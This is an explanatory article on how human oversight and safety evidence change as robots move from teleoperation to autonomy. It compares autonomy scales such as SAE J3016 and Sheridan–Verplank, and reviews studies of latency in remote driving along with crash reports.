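# From teleoperation to autonomous robots: how oversight and safety evidence change at each level of autonomy

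## Who controls a robot on the way from teleoperation to autonomy?

Teleoperation is the control of a machine by a person at a distance. Surgeons use it to move instruments from a console, and crews use it to drive ground robots across terrain that the robots could not cross alone. An autonomous robot performs its task without that control. In several intermediate arrangements, a person and a machine divide the work. The division affects safety because it determines which of them must notice a problem and which can still respond. The operator is anyone who can control, supervise or advise the robot, either nearby or remotely.

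### The control loop

To move a robot among people, someone or something has to sense the surroundings, decide what to do next, act on that decision through motors and brakes, and check that the action had the intended result. This four-step cycle, which engineers call a control loop, repeats for as long as the robot moves. In a corridor, one pass through the loop might involve capturing a camera image of a visitor, deciding to brake, slowing the wheels, and checking that the robot has stopped short of the visitor.

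*A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024) repeats a common definition of autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan, and act to reach a goal without external control. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree. Sensing, planning, and acting can move from a person to a machine separately, so a robot may take over the steering while a person still watches. The definition doesn't list checking separately, although much of what people call oversight is checking.

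A person can still set the goal at every level of autonomy. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a systematic review, classed a robot as fully autonomous even if people told it to fetch food or clean a room, as long as the robot handled every action needed for the task. By that reasoning, a nurse who orders a delivery on a tablet is not controlling the robot.

### One hospital robot, five arrangements

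The five arrangements are easiest to compare on a single machine: a wheeled robot with an arm that carries supplies around a hospital. Such robots exist. The Texas company Diligent Robotics builds one called Moxi, and The Robot Report, in *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), put it in more than 25 US hospitals. Suppose that a hospital could run a robot of this build in five different ways, and that each time a visitor steps out of a doorway into its path. (This is a thought experiment and not a history of Moxi.)

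In direct teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's motion in real time over a data link. For road vehicles, this is usually called remote driving. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of teleoperated ground robots, describes the operator sending low-level commands such as speed and steering, while the robot sends back sensor data and does not intervene. The software may highlight a hazard on the operator's screen but does not limit what the operator can command. The operator therefore has to notice the visitor in the camera picture and stop the robot. If the visitor is outside the camera's view, or the picture arrives late, the robot keeps moving.

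Under shared control, the operator stays at the controls, but the robot also influences the motion. Feng and colleagues distinguish two designs. In what they call safeguarded teleoperation, the robot checks each command against its own sensor data and blocks dangerous ones, but it does not infer the operator's destination or plan a better route. In the fuller version, the operator gives a direction and the robot handles the detailed motion, so it could slow down and steer around the visitor. In both designs, either the operator or the robot's sensors can detect the visitor and trigger the stop.

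Letting both the operator and the robot stop a movement is safer than relying on one of them only if neither can cancel the other's stop by mistake. Feng and colleagues note that whether an operator can force through a command the robot has refused depends on the design. They also describe the opposite conflict, in which the robot overrides a reasonable command. In a hospital, for example, a robot might repeatedly refuse to push past a hanging curtain. After the tenth refusal, the operator might override it out of habit, even when a patient is behind the curtain.

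Under supervised autonomy, the robot drives itself while a person watches or stays ready to take over. The robot's sensors should detect the visitor and its software should brake. The supervisor is the second line of defence and has a harder job than the driver had, because the supervisor must see the visitor, realise that the robot is not going to stop, and step in in the time left. Robots that are new to a building get similar supervision. The journalist Lisa Schencker (2022) reported in *Jetsons-style robots are invading Chicago-area hospitals, amid worker shortage* that Diligent's staff at first walk with the robots through each hospital to help them learn the way, and that the robots later travel mostly by themselves.

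A person assigned to supervise a robot may not actually be supervising it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE, defines a role by what the design expects of a person, not by what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and a hospital supervisor who is reading messages when the visitor steps out still has the role of supervisor. This convention is sensible for assigning duties, but a description of the roles is not evidence that anyone was watching.

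With remote assistance, nobody watches the robot continuously. The robot controls its own motion and asks a remote operator for information or advice when it cannot proceed. It alone has to detect the visitor and stop. The operator is contacted only if the robot then cannot continue, for example because the visitor has met a friend and the two are blocking the corridor. The operator might look through the cameras and advise the robot to wait or take another route, which the robot plans and follows itself. This help can get the delivery moving again, but it comes after the dangerous moment has passed, so it cannot be counted on to prevent a collision with the visitor.

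Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse because both involve a person at a distant screen, but they differ in who moves the vehicle. SAE's 2021 revision defined them separately and gave separate names to the people who perform them, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. A remote assistant may confirm that a route is clear while the machine keeps driving. Anyone who takes over the steering becomes a remote driver, and their control of the vehicle then depends on the data link.

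Finally, in unattended autonomy the robot performs the task and handles its own failures, and no person has the job of watching or rescuing it. Again the robot must detect the visitor and stop. It must also handle any later problems itself, such as a corridor that stays blocked, a failed camera or a low battery. The visitor may well jump aside, and a passing nurse may press a stop button if there is one, but the hospital cannot rely on either because neither person has been trained or assigned to step in.

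Company descriptions do not always make clear which of the last two arrangements applies. Diligent told The Robot Report that all of Moxi's safety and autonomy functions run on board, so the robot can finish tasks without Wi-Fi. This matters to the visitor because a network failure cannot disable a stop that does not depend on the network. But a robot that does all its computing on board may still get help from a support desk. Serve Robotics, a sidewalk delivery company that bought Diligent in January 2026, says in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics* that Moxi has made more than 1.25 million "autonomous deliveries". That count does not show how many deliveries included a call for help, which one would need to know before taking the help away.

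The operator can leave the robot alone for progressively longer across the five arrangements. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026) draws the same contrast between a fully teleoperated robot, which needs a person for the whole task, and a delivery robot, which can take orders at intervals and work without oversight in between. Engineers have published several scales that divide this range more finely or by other criteria.

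### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a heavy robot moving through a corridor where patients walk. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The same robot at the same speed poses a greater risk on a ward for people recovering from hip surgery than in a staff-only basement, although the hazard has not changed.

An intervention is any act by which a person changes, stops or takes over what the robot is doing. A nurse who presses a stop button intervenes, and so does a remote operator who redirects the robot to another corridor.

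The operational design domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which engineers designed an autonomous function. Serve Robotics' annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) lists road type, speed range and environmental conditions among the things that define it. For a hospital robot, the list would include floors, doors, lifts and perhaps visiting hours. Two robots of the same model can have different domains. When Schencker visited Elmhurst Hospital in Illinois in 2022, the hospital robot Moxi had learned to use lifts at other hospitals but not there, so it waited by the lift and asked aloud for help.

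Fallback is what a person or the machine does to reduce risk after a failure or when the machine leaves its operational design domain. It aims to reach a minimal risk condition, which is often a standstill. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) follows SAE in applying the term to trips that a vehicle cannot or should not complete. Under its definition, either a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to that condition. Stopping is not always the safest choice. A robot that stops across the doors of an operating theatre will not run into anyone, but it endangers the patient on the trolley behind it by blocking the way.

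UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems uses a more cautious phrase. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, dates the final text to June 2026 and lists among the late amendments a change in one annex from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than before, which is easier to demonstrate than that the risk is as low as possible.

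A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes it as the approach that a new UN technical regulation on automated driving emphasises, in place of a single pass mark. For the hospital robot, the stated use would specify the floors, the speed, the load and the operator's role. An argument that relies on an attentive supervisor does not show that the same robot is safe without one.

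### Three questions, and a robot that changes arrangement

Three questions apply to every arrangement. What can go wrong? Where can a person step in? What would show that it is safe?

A human operator can catch a robot's mistakes, but can also send it the wrong way or lose the connection halfway through a turn. In its *Form 10-K*, Serve warns investors about safety incidents "arising from human supervision, connectivity issues, third-party software, or automation". Removing the operator prevents the failures that come with remote control, but also removes the person who could catch the robot's mistakes.

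The safety evidence a robot needs depends on whether a person can step in. Under direct teleoperation, a person can step in at any moment while the link works, so the evidence has to cover the operator's eyesight, training and reaction time as well as the link. In unattended operation, no assigned person can step in, so the evidence has to show that the robot detects people and stops for them, and that it still reaches a safe state when one of its parts has failed. A thousand hours of good driving by a skilled operator are little evidence that the robot can do these things itself.

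A robot may pass through several control arrangements in a single job. Feng and colleagues treat their categories as points on a continuum and note that real systems often blend them, shifting authority with the terrain, the robot's abilities and the operator's workload. Serve's sidewalk robots, which numbered more than 2,000 at the end of 2025, are one example. According to the company's *Form 10-K*, remote supervisors monitor the fleet over video and help when necessary, for instance at street crossings, and a team member goes out in person when a robot is damaged or too low on battery to return.

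A robot can also return to full teleoperation. Communications of the ACM described a centre in Singapore where the company Cognicept had 14 remote operators. When an alert showed that a robot was in trouble, an operator looked through its cameras, took control, steered it free or corrected its location, and let it carry on. Cognicept expected to cut robot failure rates from around 25% in some cases to 1%. It had not measured this reduction, and the failures were cases of robots getting stuck, so the figures don't cover injuries to people.

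*Multilateral Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration for Robotic Nursing Assistance* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2024) describes a laboratory study in which control switched between a robot and a human helper. A nursing robot had to collect eight medicines from a shelf while a remote participant supervised. When the robot could not find an item, its software generated an error code and sent a request for help either to the participant or to a second person in the room. The helper could move the camera, mark the right box on the screen or tell the robot to grasp it. The robot then resumed on its own.

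Twenty participants each answered maths questions on the same screen to imitate a busy shift. They finished faster when the second person was available. In one version of the test, the robot's software chose whom to ask and sent 75% of the problems to the person in the room. The remote participants then answered more maths questions per minute than when they worked alone, and spent less of their time looking at the robot's controls.

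Genua and colleagues saw this as a gain in efficiency, and it would be one for a hospital short of nurses. It is less clearly good for the visitor in the corridor, because the person whose job was to watch the robot was watching it less. The study did not test whether participants would have caught a dangerous movement, and the second person was an experimenter who, unlike a ward nurse, was always on hand.

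Also, at each switch, the operator may believe that the robot is in control while its software is waiting for a command, or the reverse. Genua and colleagues gave the helper in the room a checkmark to click when the problem was solved, which returned the robot to autonomous operation.

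## What do the existing autonomy scales measure?

A level of autonomy is a position on a scale that describes how a task is divided between a machine and a person. Researchers have published such scales since the 1970s for machines including undersea vehicles, cars and surgical robots. Two scales can rate the same machine very differently because they measure different things. Some grade how much say a person has in a decision, while the levels for road vehicles depend on who drives and who responds when something fails.

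### Who decides and who acts

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles, and how a computer could share that work. Their scale has ten levels. In the wording later researchers usually repeat, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4, which the person can ignore. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

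From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it always informs them afterwards, at level 8 only if they ask, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most when no operator is available to respond. If a hospital delivery robot finds its corridor blocked and plans a detour through a ward, at level 5 it waits until someone approves. At level 6, it takes the detour once the time for a veto runs out, even if the operator is away or the network has failed.

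A single number also cannot show that a robot is highly automated in one part of its work and barely automated in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A hospital robot might map a ward by itself (high for acquisition and analysis), leave the choice of route to a nurse (low for decision), and then drive the route alone (high for action). *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, uses the same four stages for farm robots, with a ten-point scale for the decision and action stages.

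Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant their model to help designers choose what to automate. They argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. The designer therefore first considers how a proposed level of automation would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

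Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers (2014), in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, wrote a ten-level scale specifically for robots that work with people. At each level, they assigned sensing, planning and acting to the human, the robot or both:

- **Manual:** the person does everything.
- **Teleoperation:** the person plans, and the robot helps to carry out the action.
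- **Assisted teleoperation:** the robot also steps in by itself, for example to steer away from an obstacle.
- **Batch processing:** the person plans the task and the robot carries it out.
- **Decision support:** both develop plans, and the person picks one for the robot to carry out.
- **Shared control with human initiative:** the robot does the task, while a person monitors its progress and may step in.
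- **Shared control with robot initiative:** the robot does the task and asks for help when it has difficulty.
- **Executive control:** the person sets only a high-level goal.
- **Supervisory control:** the robot does the whole task while a person watches continuously and can override it.
- **Full autonomy:** the robot does the whole task without human intervention.

Beer and colleagues also set out a procedure for choosing a level. The designer defines the task, decides which parts of it the robot should perform, and then assesses how well the robot can perform them. What the robot should do depends on how serious a mistake would be, who would be responsible for it, and how complex the surroundings are. The designer then matches the answers to a level and considers how that level would affect the people involved, including their workload and trust. Separating "should" from "can" is useful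 because a hospital may still want a nurse to decide which of two patients gets painkillers first, even if a robot may be able to do so.

### Who drives and who responds to a failure

SAE's taxonomy for road vehicles, J3016, has six levels. SAE first published it in 2014, largely adopting a German scale and adding a top level. The April 2021 revision was still the version in SAE's catalogue in March 2026.

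The levels are based on what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

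| SAE level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to events | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
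| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, and the person may look away. They need only be "receptive", meaning able to notice and respond to an alert or an obvious fault. SAE compares this with hearing a telephone ring, which doesn't require monitoring the telephone.

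Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person or the system must perform the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its operational design domain. A Level 3 system asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then either drives on or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Some Level 3 vehicles can pull over by themselves if the road has a clear shoulder. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told SAE International in 2021 that such a vehicle is still Level 3 because it might fail on a bridge that has no shoulder. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whether or not anyone responds.

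If the person in a Level 3 vehicle never responds to a request to take over, the vehicle may still stop in its lane. SAE classifies that stop as "failure mitigation", not fallback, so the feature does not raise the vehicle to Level 4.

### Remote driving and remote advice

J3016 defines driving automation as hardware and software performing part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. SAE does not count remote driving as automation because a person performs the driving task. A remote driver does not have to be far from the car. For example, a person in the back seat can be a remote driver if they hold down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself and let go when a dog runs into the car's path. This parking feature is Level 2, and the person with the key fob must still watch for hazards.

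This definition gives an odd result when a driverless vehicle gets stuck. Wendling's example was a vehicle that meets a double-parked car and can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line into the opposing lane. The vehicle signals a person in an operations centre. It is Level 3 if that person steers it past the car with a joystick, but Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle drives past the car itself.

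The two rescues are treated differently for a good reason: the joystick needs a working link throughout the manoeuvre, whereas a vehicle that already has its instructions may be able to finish without one. But the SAE level does not measure how much safety depends on the remote person's judgement. In another SAE example, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. If the assistant is wrong, the vehicle may hit something solid, even though nobody was driving it remotely.

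Wendling's rule also seems stricter than parts of J3016. The standard gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that suffers a failure and parks at the side of a campus road, after which a remote driver takes it back to its yard. SAE still calls the vehicle Level 4, presumably because it had reached a minimal risk condition before anyone took over. A vehicle waiting behind a double-parked car may be just as safe. The level should depend on whether the vehicle needed the remote driver to become safe or only to continue its trip. A company would have to count these two kinds of remote takeover separately before anyone could infer a level from the counts.

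### The five arrangements on the four scales

None of these scales was designed around the five arrangements, from direct teleoperation to unattended autonomy, so the placements below are approximate.

| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Parasuraman and colleagues | Beer and colleagues | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 1, or up to 4 if software suggests actions | Low for decision and action; varies for information | Teleoperation | 0, with a remote driver |
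| Shared control | No clear place | Mixed across the stages | Assisted teleoperation | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Supervised autonomy | 6 or above | High at most stages | Shared control with human initiative, or supervisory control | 2 or 3; also 4 during testing |
| Remote assistance | 7 or above until the robot is stuck, then lower | High until the robot is stuck, then lower for analysis or decision | Shared control with robot initiative | 4 or 5 |
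| Unattended autonomy | 7 to 10 | High at all four stages | Executive control or full autonomy | 4 or 5 |

Shared control fits the existing scales worst. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe a decision that one side proposes and the other accepts or rejects, but an operator and a robot that steer together may adjust the motion many times a second. Under J3016, a system that only brakes in an emergency does not count as driving automation because it does not act on a sustained basis. A remotely driven vehicle that brakes automatically to avoid hitting people is therefore at Level 0, the same level as one without this protection.

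The term "shared control" can also mean different things. At both levels that Beer and colleagues call by this name, the robot does the task while a person monitors it or waits for a request. If a manufacturer tells a hospital that its robot uses shared control, the hospital should ask whether anyone is at the controls.

Autonomy scales do not always order their levels by how long the operator can look away. Beer and colleagues put supervisory control, in which a person watches continuously, just below full autonomy and above the level at which the robot calls for help, even though the operator can look away for longer when the robot calls for help.

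The most serious mismatch is at SAE Level 4, which can cover three of the five arrangements. A prototype designed for Level 4 keeps that level during road tests, even while a test driver supervises it and takes over when necessary. It stays at Level 4 when the company removes the test driver and keeps remote assistants on call, and also if the company later removes the assistants.

### Does a higher level mean a safer robot?

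A level describes what a feature is designed to do. SAE acknowledges that no complete set of tests could verify the level of an automated driving feature, and leaves the manufacturer to assign it. A feature designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 3 feature remains Level 3 when its user falls asleep. A regulator who knows the level therefore knows what the manufacturer expects, but still needs evidence that the vehicle and its user can perform as expected.

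The scales that describe human decision-making have a similar weakness. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and wrote of "a frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what people observe in real life. For example, an operator who has approved forty sensible detours may approve the forty-first without reading it, and the robot would still be at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

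Critics also object that the scales reduce several dimensions to one number. SAE partly agrees. The division of work between person and machine is independent of the conditions in which the machine operates, but J3016 combines the two "for simplification". Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep almost everything out of their way. A Level 3 car on an open road in bad weather has a much harder job despite its lower level. SAE therefore asks engineers to state the operational design domain alongside the level, but people often cite the level alone.

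Other researchers divide autonomy differently. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* repeats a distinction between self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. A hospital robot could be highly self-sufficient without being self-directed at all. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends four separate descriptions for clinical systems: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. A buyer would find four descriptions less convenient than a single number but would learn much more from them about when a clinician has to be present.

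A higher level is also not necessarily a safer one, though the numbering and J3016's description of its categories as "a step-wise progression" can suggest otherwise. SAE says its levels name different divisions of work and imply no ranking by merit or technical sophistication. The shuttle and the car show why the levels don't work as a safety ranking. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has the same problem at the top, where a robot that always reports its actions is at level 7 and one that reports only when it decides to is at level 9, even though the second robot is harder to oversee and no better at avoiding people.

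Defenders of J3016 reply that critics judge it by a purpose it was never meant to serve. Wendling called it a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent, and said that people could not have these arguments without its vocabulary. SAE built the levels to clarify the driver's role and to help lawmakers define what their rules cover, and firm boundaries help with this. Wendling told SAE International that "there are no in-betweens" such as Level 2-Plus, because a driver has to know whether they may stop watching the road. A system that does all the driving but occasionally makes mistakes still needs an attentive driver.

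This reply convincingly answers the complaint that levels do not measure performance, because someone has to assign the duty of watching before anyone can test whether people perform it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about hidden dimensions, because remote assistance is itself a role, and J3016 defines it but gives it no level of its own. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how the document has already grown from a set of technical terms to cover human roles, and later fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

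### An alternative with two axes

*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from four conferences and journals to see how researchers use the word "autonomy". In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label for a robot. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those, autonomy meant that the robot worked with little or no human involvement. Four people checked an initial set of 40 papers together, but one person classified most of the rest alone, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

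Kim and colleagues objected to the assumption that human and robot involvement must add up to a fixed total, so that a person who does 90% of the work leaves 10% for the robot. They put the two on separate axes. Operational autonomy is how little the human operator is involved while the robot runs. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot itself pursues a goal. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones can both need much human involvement, but the drones also do a lot themselves. A robot that wanders at random needs no operator and has no goal, so it is high on the operational axis and low on the intentional one.

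In shared autonomy, the person and the robot are both purposefully involved. They may take turns or act at the same time, as when a person sets the speed and direction of an arm that makes its own movements. The hazards differ because simultaneous commands can conflict, while taking turns requires a handover.

The other three forms describe the robot's behaviour more closely. Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which people leave that behaviour unspecified before the robot starts. Cognitive autonomy covers its reasoning and decisions, and physical autonomy covers its movement and energy supply. For example, two hospital robots may both run without an operator, one along a fixed route and the other along routes it plans itself. An engineer can inspect every doorway on the fixed route, but assessing the second robot also requires evidence about routes it has not yet planned. Sheridan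 and Verplank's scale could put both robots at the same level, while this taxonomy separates them. However, Kim and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to measure non-deterministic autonomy.

Separating the forms may also explain results that seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which greater autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced trust. They suggest that the first was about how often a human intervened and the second about the robot's cognitive abilities. They also cite a study by Torre and colleagues in which people were less likely to swerve to avoid a robot when it was autonomous than when it was teleoperated. If visitors in a hospital corridor did the same, the robot would have to do more to avoid them after its operator left.

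The taxonomy comes from research on how people interact with robots. None of its six forms of autonomy specifies who performs fallback, which is where safety engineers most need detail. If a robot's camera failed and it stopped across a fire door, high ratings for operational and intentional autonomy would not show whose job it was to move it.

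## What can go wrong when a person drives a robot through a data link?

In direct teleoperation, the operator sees and steers only through the data link. The link can be slow or drop out, and an attacker can take it over. Even a perfect link gives the operator less information than a driver would get from inside the vehicle.

### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a remotely driven car. A camera captures the scene, a computer in the car encodes (compresses) the video, and a mobile network carries it to the operator's station, where a screen displays it. The operator recognises the pedestrian and presses the brake pedal. The station sends the command back over the network, and the car's actuators, the devices that move its steering and brakes, carry it out. Latency is the delay between an event at one end of the link and the arrival of the resulting signal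 at the other.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed this loop on a research car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and the car's, and used a light in front of the car's camera to time the video. Over a commercial 5G network, the delay averaged 499 milliseconds, excluding the operator's reaction time.

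| Stage | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Preparing and encoding the video | 39 ms |
| Network, car to operator | 15 ms |
| Decoding and display | 19 ms |
| Reading the operator's wheel and processing the command | 25 ms |
| Network, operator to car | 10 ms |
| Steering actuator | 270 ms |

The network contributed only about 25 ms, so a faster one would hardly have helped this car. Provost and colleagues estimated the camera and actuator figures by subtracting the measured stages from the total. The car was parked, so the test doesn't cover what happens when a moving car switches masts. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), which tested a moving car, reports steering delays of up to 750 ms and concludes that the system was safe only below 20 km/h.

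The effect of the delay on braking is easy to calculate. The stopping distance is

d = v(t_link + t_reaction) + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t_link is the total delay in both directions, t_reaction is the operator's reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², a link delay of 0.3 seconds gives these results:

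| Speed | No link delay | 0.3 s link delay | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 30.0 m | 34.1 m | 4.2 m |
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 6.1 m | 7.5 m | 1.3 m |

The extra metres matter more than they may seem to, because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. The remotely driven car would still be moving at about 25 km/h at the point where a driver on board would have stopped from 50 km/h. In the 10 mph case, it would still be moving at 9 mph.

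The operator can compensate by driving more slowly. In this example, slowing from 50 to about 46 km/h brings the stopping distance back to 30 metres. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) presents an algorithm that suggests lower speeds as latency rises and also accounts for curves and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

### How much delay can an operator handle?

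Delay also makes steering harder, which the formula does not account for. An operator who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further. When both movements take effect, the car swings too far and the operator has to correct in the other direction. This can also happen without a human operator. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) studied an automatic lane keeper that steered from delayed video, and its performance did not decline in proportion to the delay.

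In a 2019 simulator study, reprinted in Neumeier's thesis, Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive with added delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. The tasks included weaving between pylons, parking and a double curve. Driving was not significantly worse at 150 ms but was clearly worse at 300 ms, especially among the pylons. People could often cope with 300 ms in simple or slow tasks.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, found a similar threshold for a simulated mobile robot. Ten people steered it along a route with a joystick, with commands delayed by 0 to 500 ms. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 ms, and levelled off after 400 ms, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a maximum allowable delay. This limit seems too high,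 because participants were already driving significantly worse by 300 ms.

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, varied delay and video quality together. Twenty-five people drove a simulated car through situations that an automated car might not handle, including a box rolling into the road, pedestrians getting off a bus and a faulty level crossing. Participants made more steering corrections with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms and crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6.

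With 300 ms of added delay and the better of the two degraded video settings, participants' driving speed stayed within 2 km/h of what it was under the best conditions, so an operator's speed is a poor sign of whether the link is good enough. Heart rate rose with both delay and poor video, and Trautmannsheimer and colleagues propose using it as an early warning of overload. However, their results table shows both heart rate and the time between heartbeats increasing with delay, although one should fall as the other rises.

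These thresholds are hard to compare because the studies counted delay differently. The simulator that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues used already had a delay of about 413 ms before they added any, so the total delay in their "300 ms" condition was about 700 ms. Some published limits also come from different tasks. The finding that Provost and colleagues cite, that performance starts to degrade after 100 ms and becomes unacceptable after 500 ms, comes from a 2002 study of multiplayer games. Anyone setting a delay limit for a real robot has to specify the speed, the task and which parts of the loop the limit includes.

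Varying delay can be worse than constant delay because the operator cannot learn to allow for it. If every command takes 200 ms, an operator can start each turn slightly early. If the delay varies between 100 and 400 ms, a car travelling at 50 km/h may respond to the same wheel movement at points up to about 4 metres apart. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which operators tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. Neumeier and colleagues did not find that variable delay consistently made driving worse, so the effect probably depends on how large and how sudden the changes are. Delay can change by large amounts on real roads. Neumeier measured mobile networks from moving cars in Germany and concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but the variation made it difficult to use at all times.

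### When the operator can feel the delay

Some remotely controlled arms send contact forces back to the operator's handle, so that a surgeon, for example, can feel the arm touch tissue. Delay can make such an arm unstable. When the arm presses against a firm surface without delay, the handle pushes back in proportion to how far the operator's hand has moved in. With delay, it pushes back according to where the hand was a moment ago, so the push is too weak as the hand moves in and too strong as it moves out. Each cycle adds energy, and the arm can start to bounce against the surface harder and harder.

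If the surface acts like a spring of stiffness K and the round trip takes a short time T, the force on the handle is approximately

F = Kx − KTv

where x is how far the hand has pushed in and v is its speed. The first term is the ordinary spring force. The second acts like negative friction, and the bouncing dies away only if the real damping in the hand and the machine is greater than KT. For a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a delay of 0.1 seconds, that is 100 newton-seconds per metre. A stiffer surface or a longer delay needs proportionally more damping.

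A designer can weaken or remove the force feedback, but the operator then feels less of what the arm is doing. *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023) tested undelayed touch cues on 41 students placing objects remotely. Their performance did not differ significantly from performance with no delay, although a study of this size could miss a real difference. An undelayed cue has to be predicted, because a force measured at the robot would have to cross the link first. The prediction may be wrong if the arm touches something unexpected.

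### What the screen leaves out

A remote driver cannot feel the car brake, tilt or slide, and has to judge these movements mostly from camera images, in which distance and speed are harder to estimate. The best record of the consequences comes from Las Vegas, where the company Vay runs a car-sharing service with remote drivers. Vay's drivers watch the camera views on three screens and hear the traffic through headphones. On-screen lines mark the car's planned path, and a gauge shows the acceleration and braking forces that the driver cannot feel.

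*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed 14,292 km of remote driving by 25 trainees at Vay. A safety driver in the car intervened 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or about 1.3 times per 100 km. Common mistakes included braking late for signs and reacting too late to other road users. Hans and Adamy judged that two of the interventions prevented likely damage to the car. Many of the others were for milder errors, such as failing to stop at a stop sign.

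Takeovers became much rarer over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. Braking was the hardest skill. In a survey, 11 of 19 remote drivers called it challenging, and several described learning to brake earlier or to use the markings on the screen. These results are encouraging for training, but Hans works for Vay, which supported the study. The cars also drove only in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, and the takeover count excludes technical failures.

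Official US crash data include a few crashes under remote driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Tesla's filings up to mid-June 2026 describe three crashes while a remote operator was driving:

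- **July 2025:** the automated system would not move forward, so an operator took over and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- **January 2026:** an operator took over after a request for help with navigation and hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
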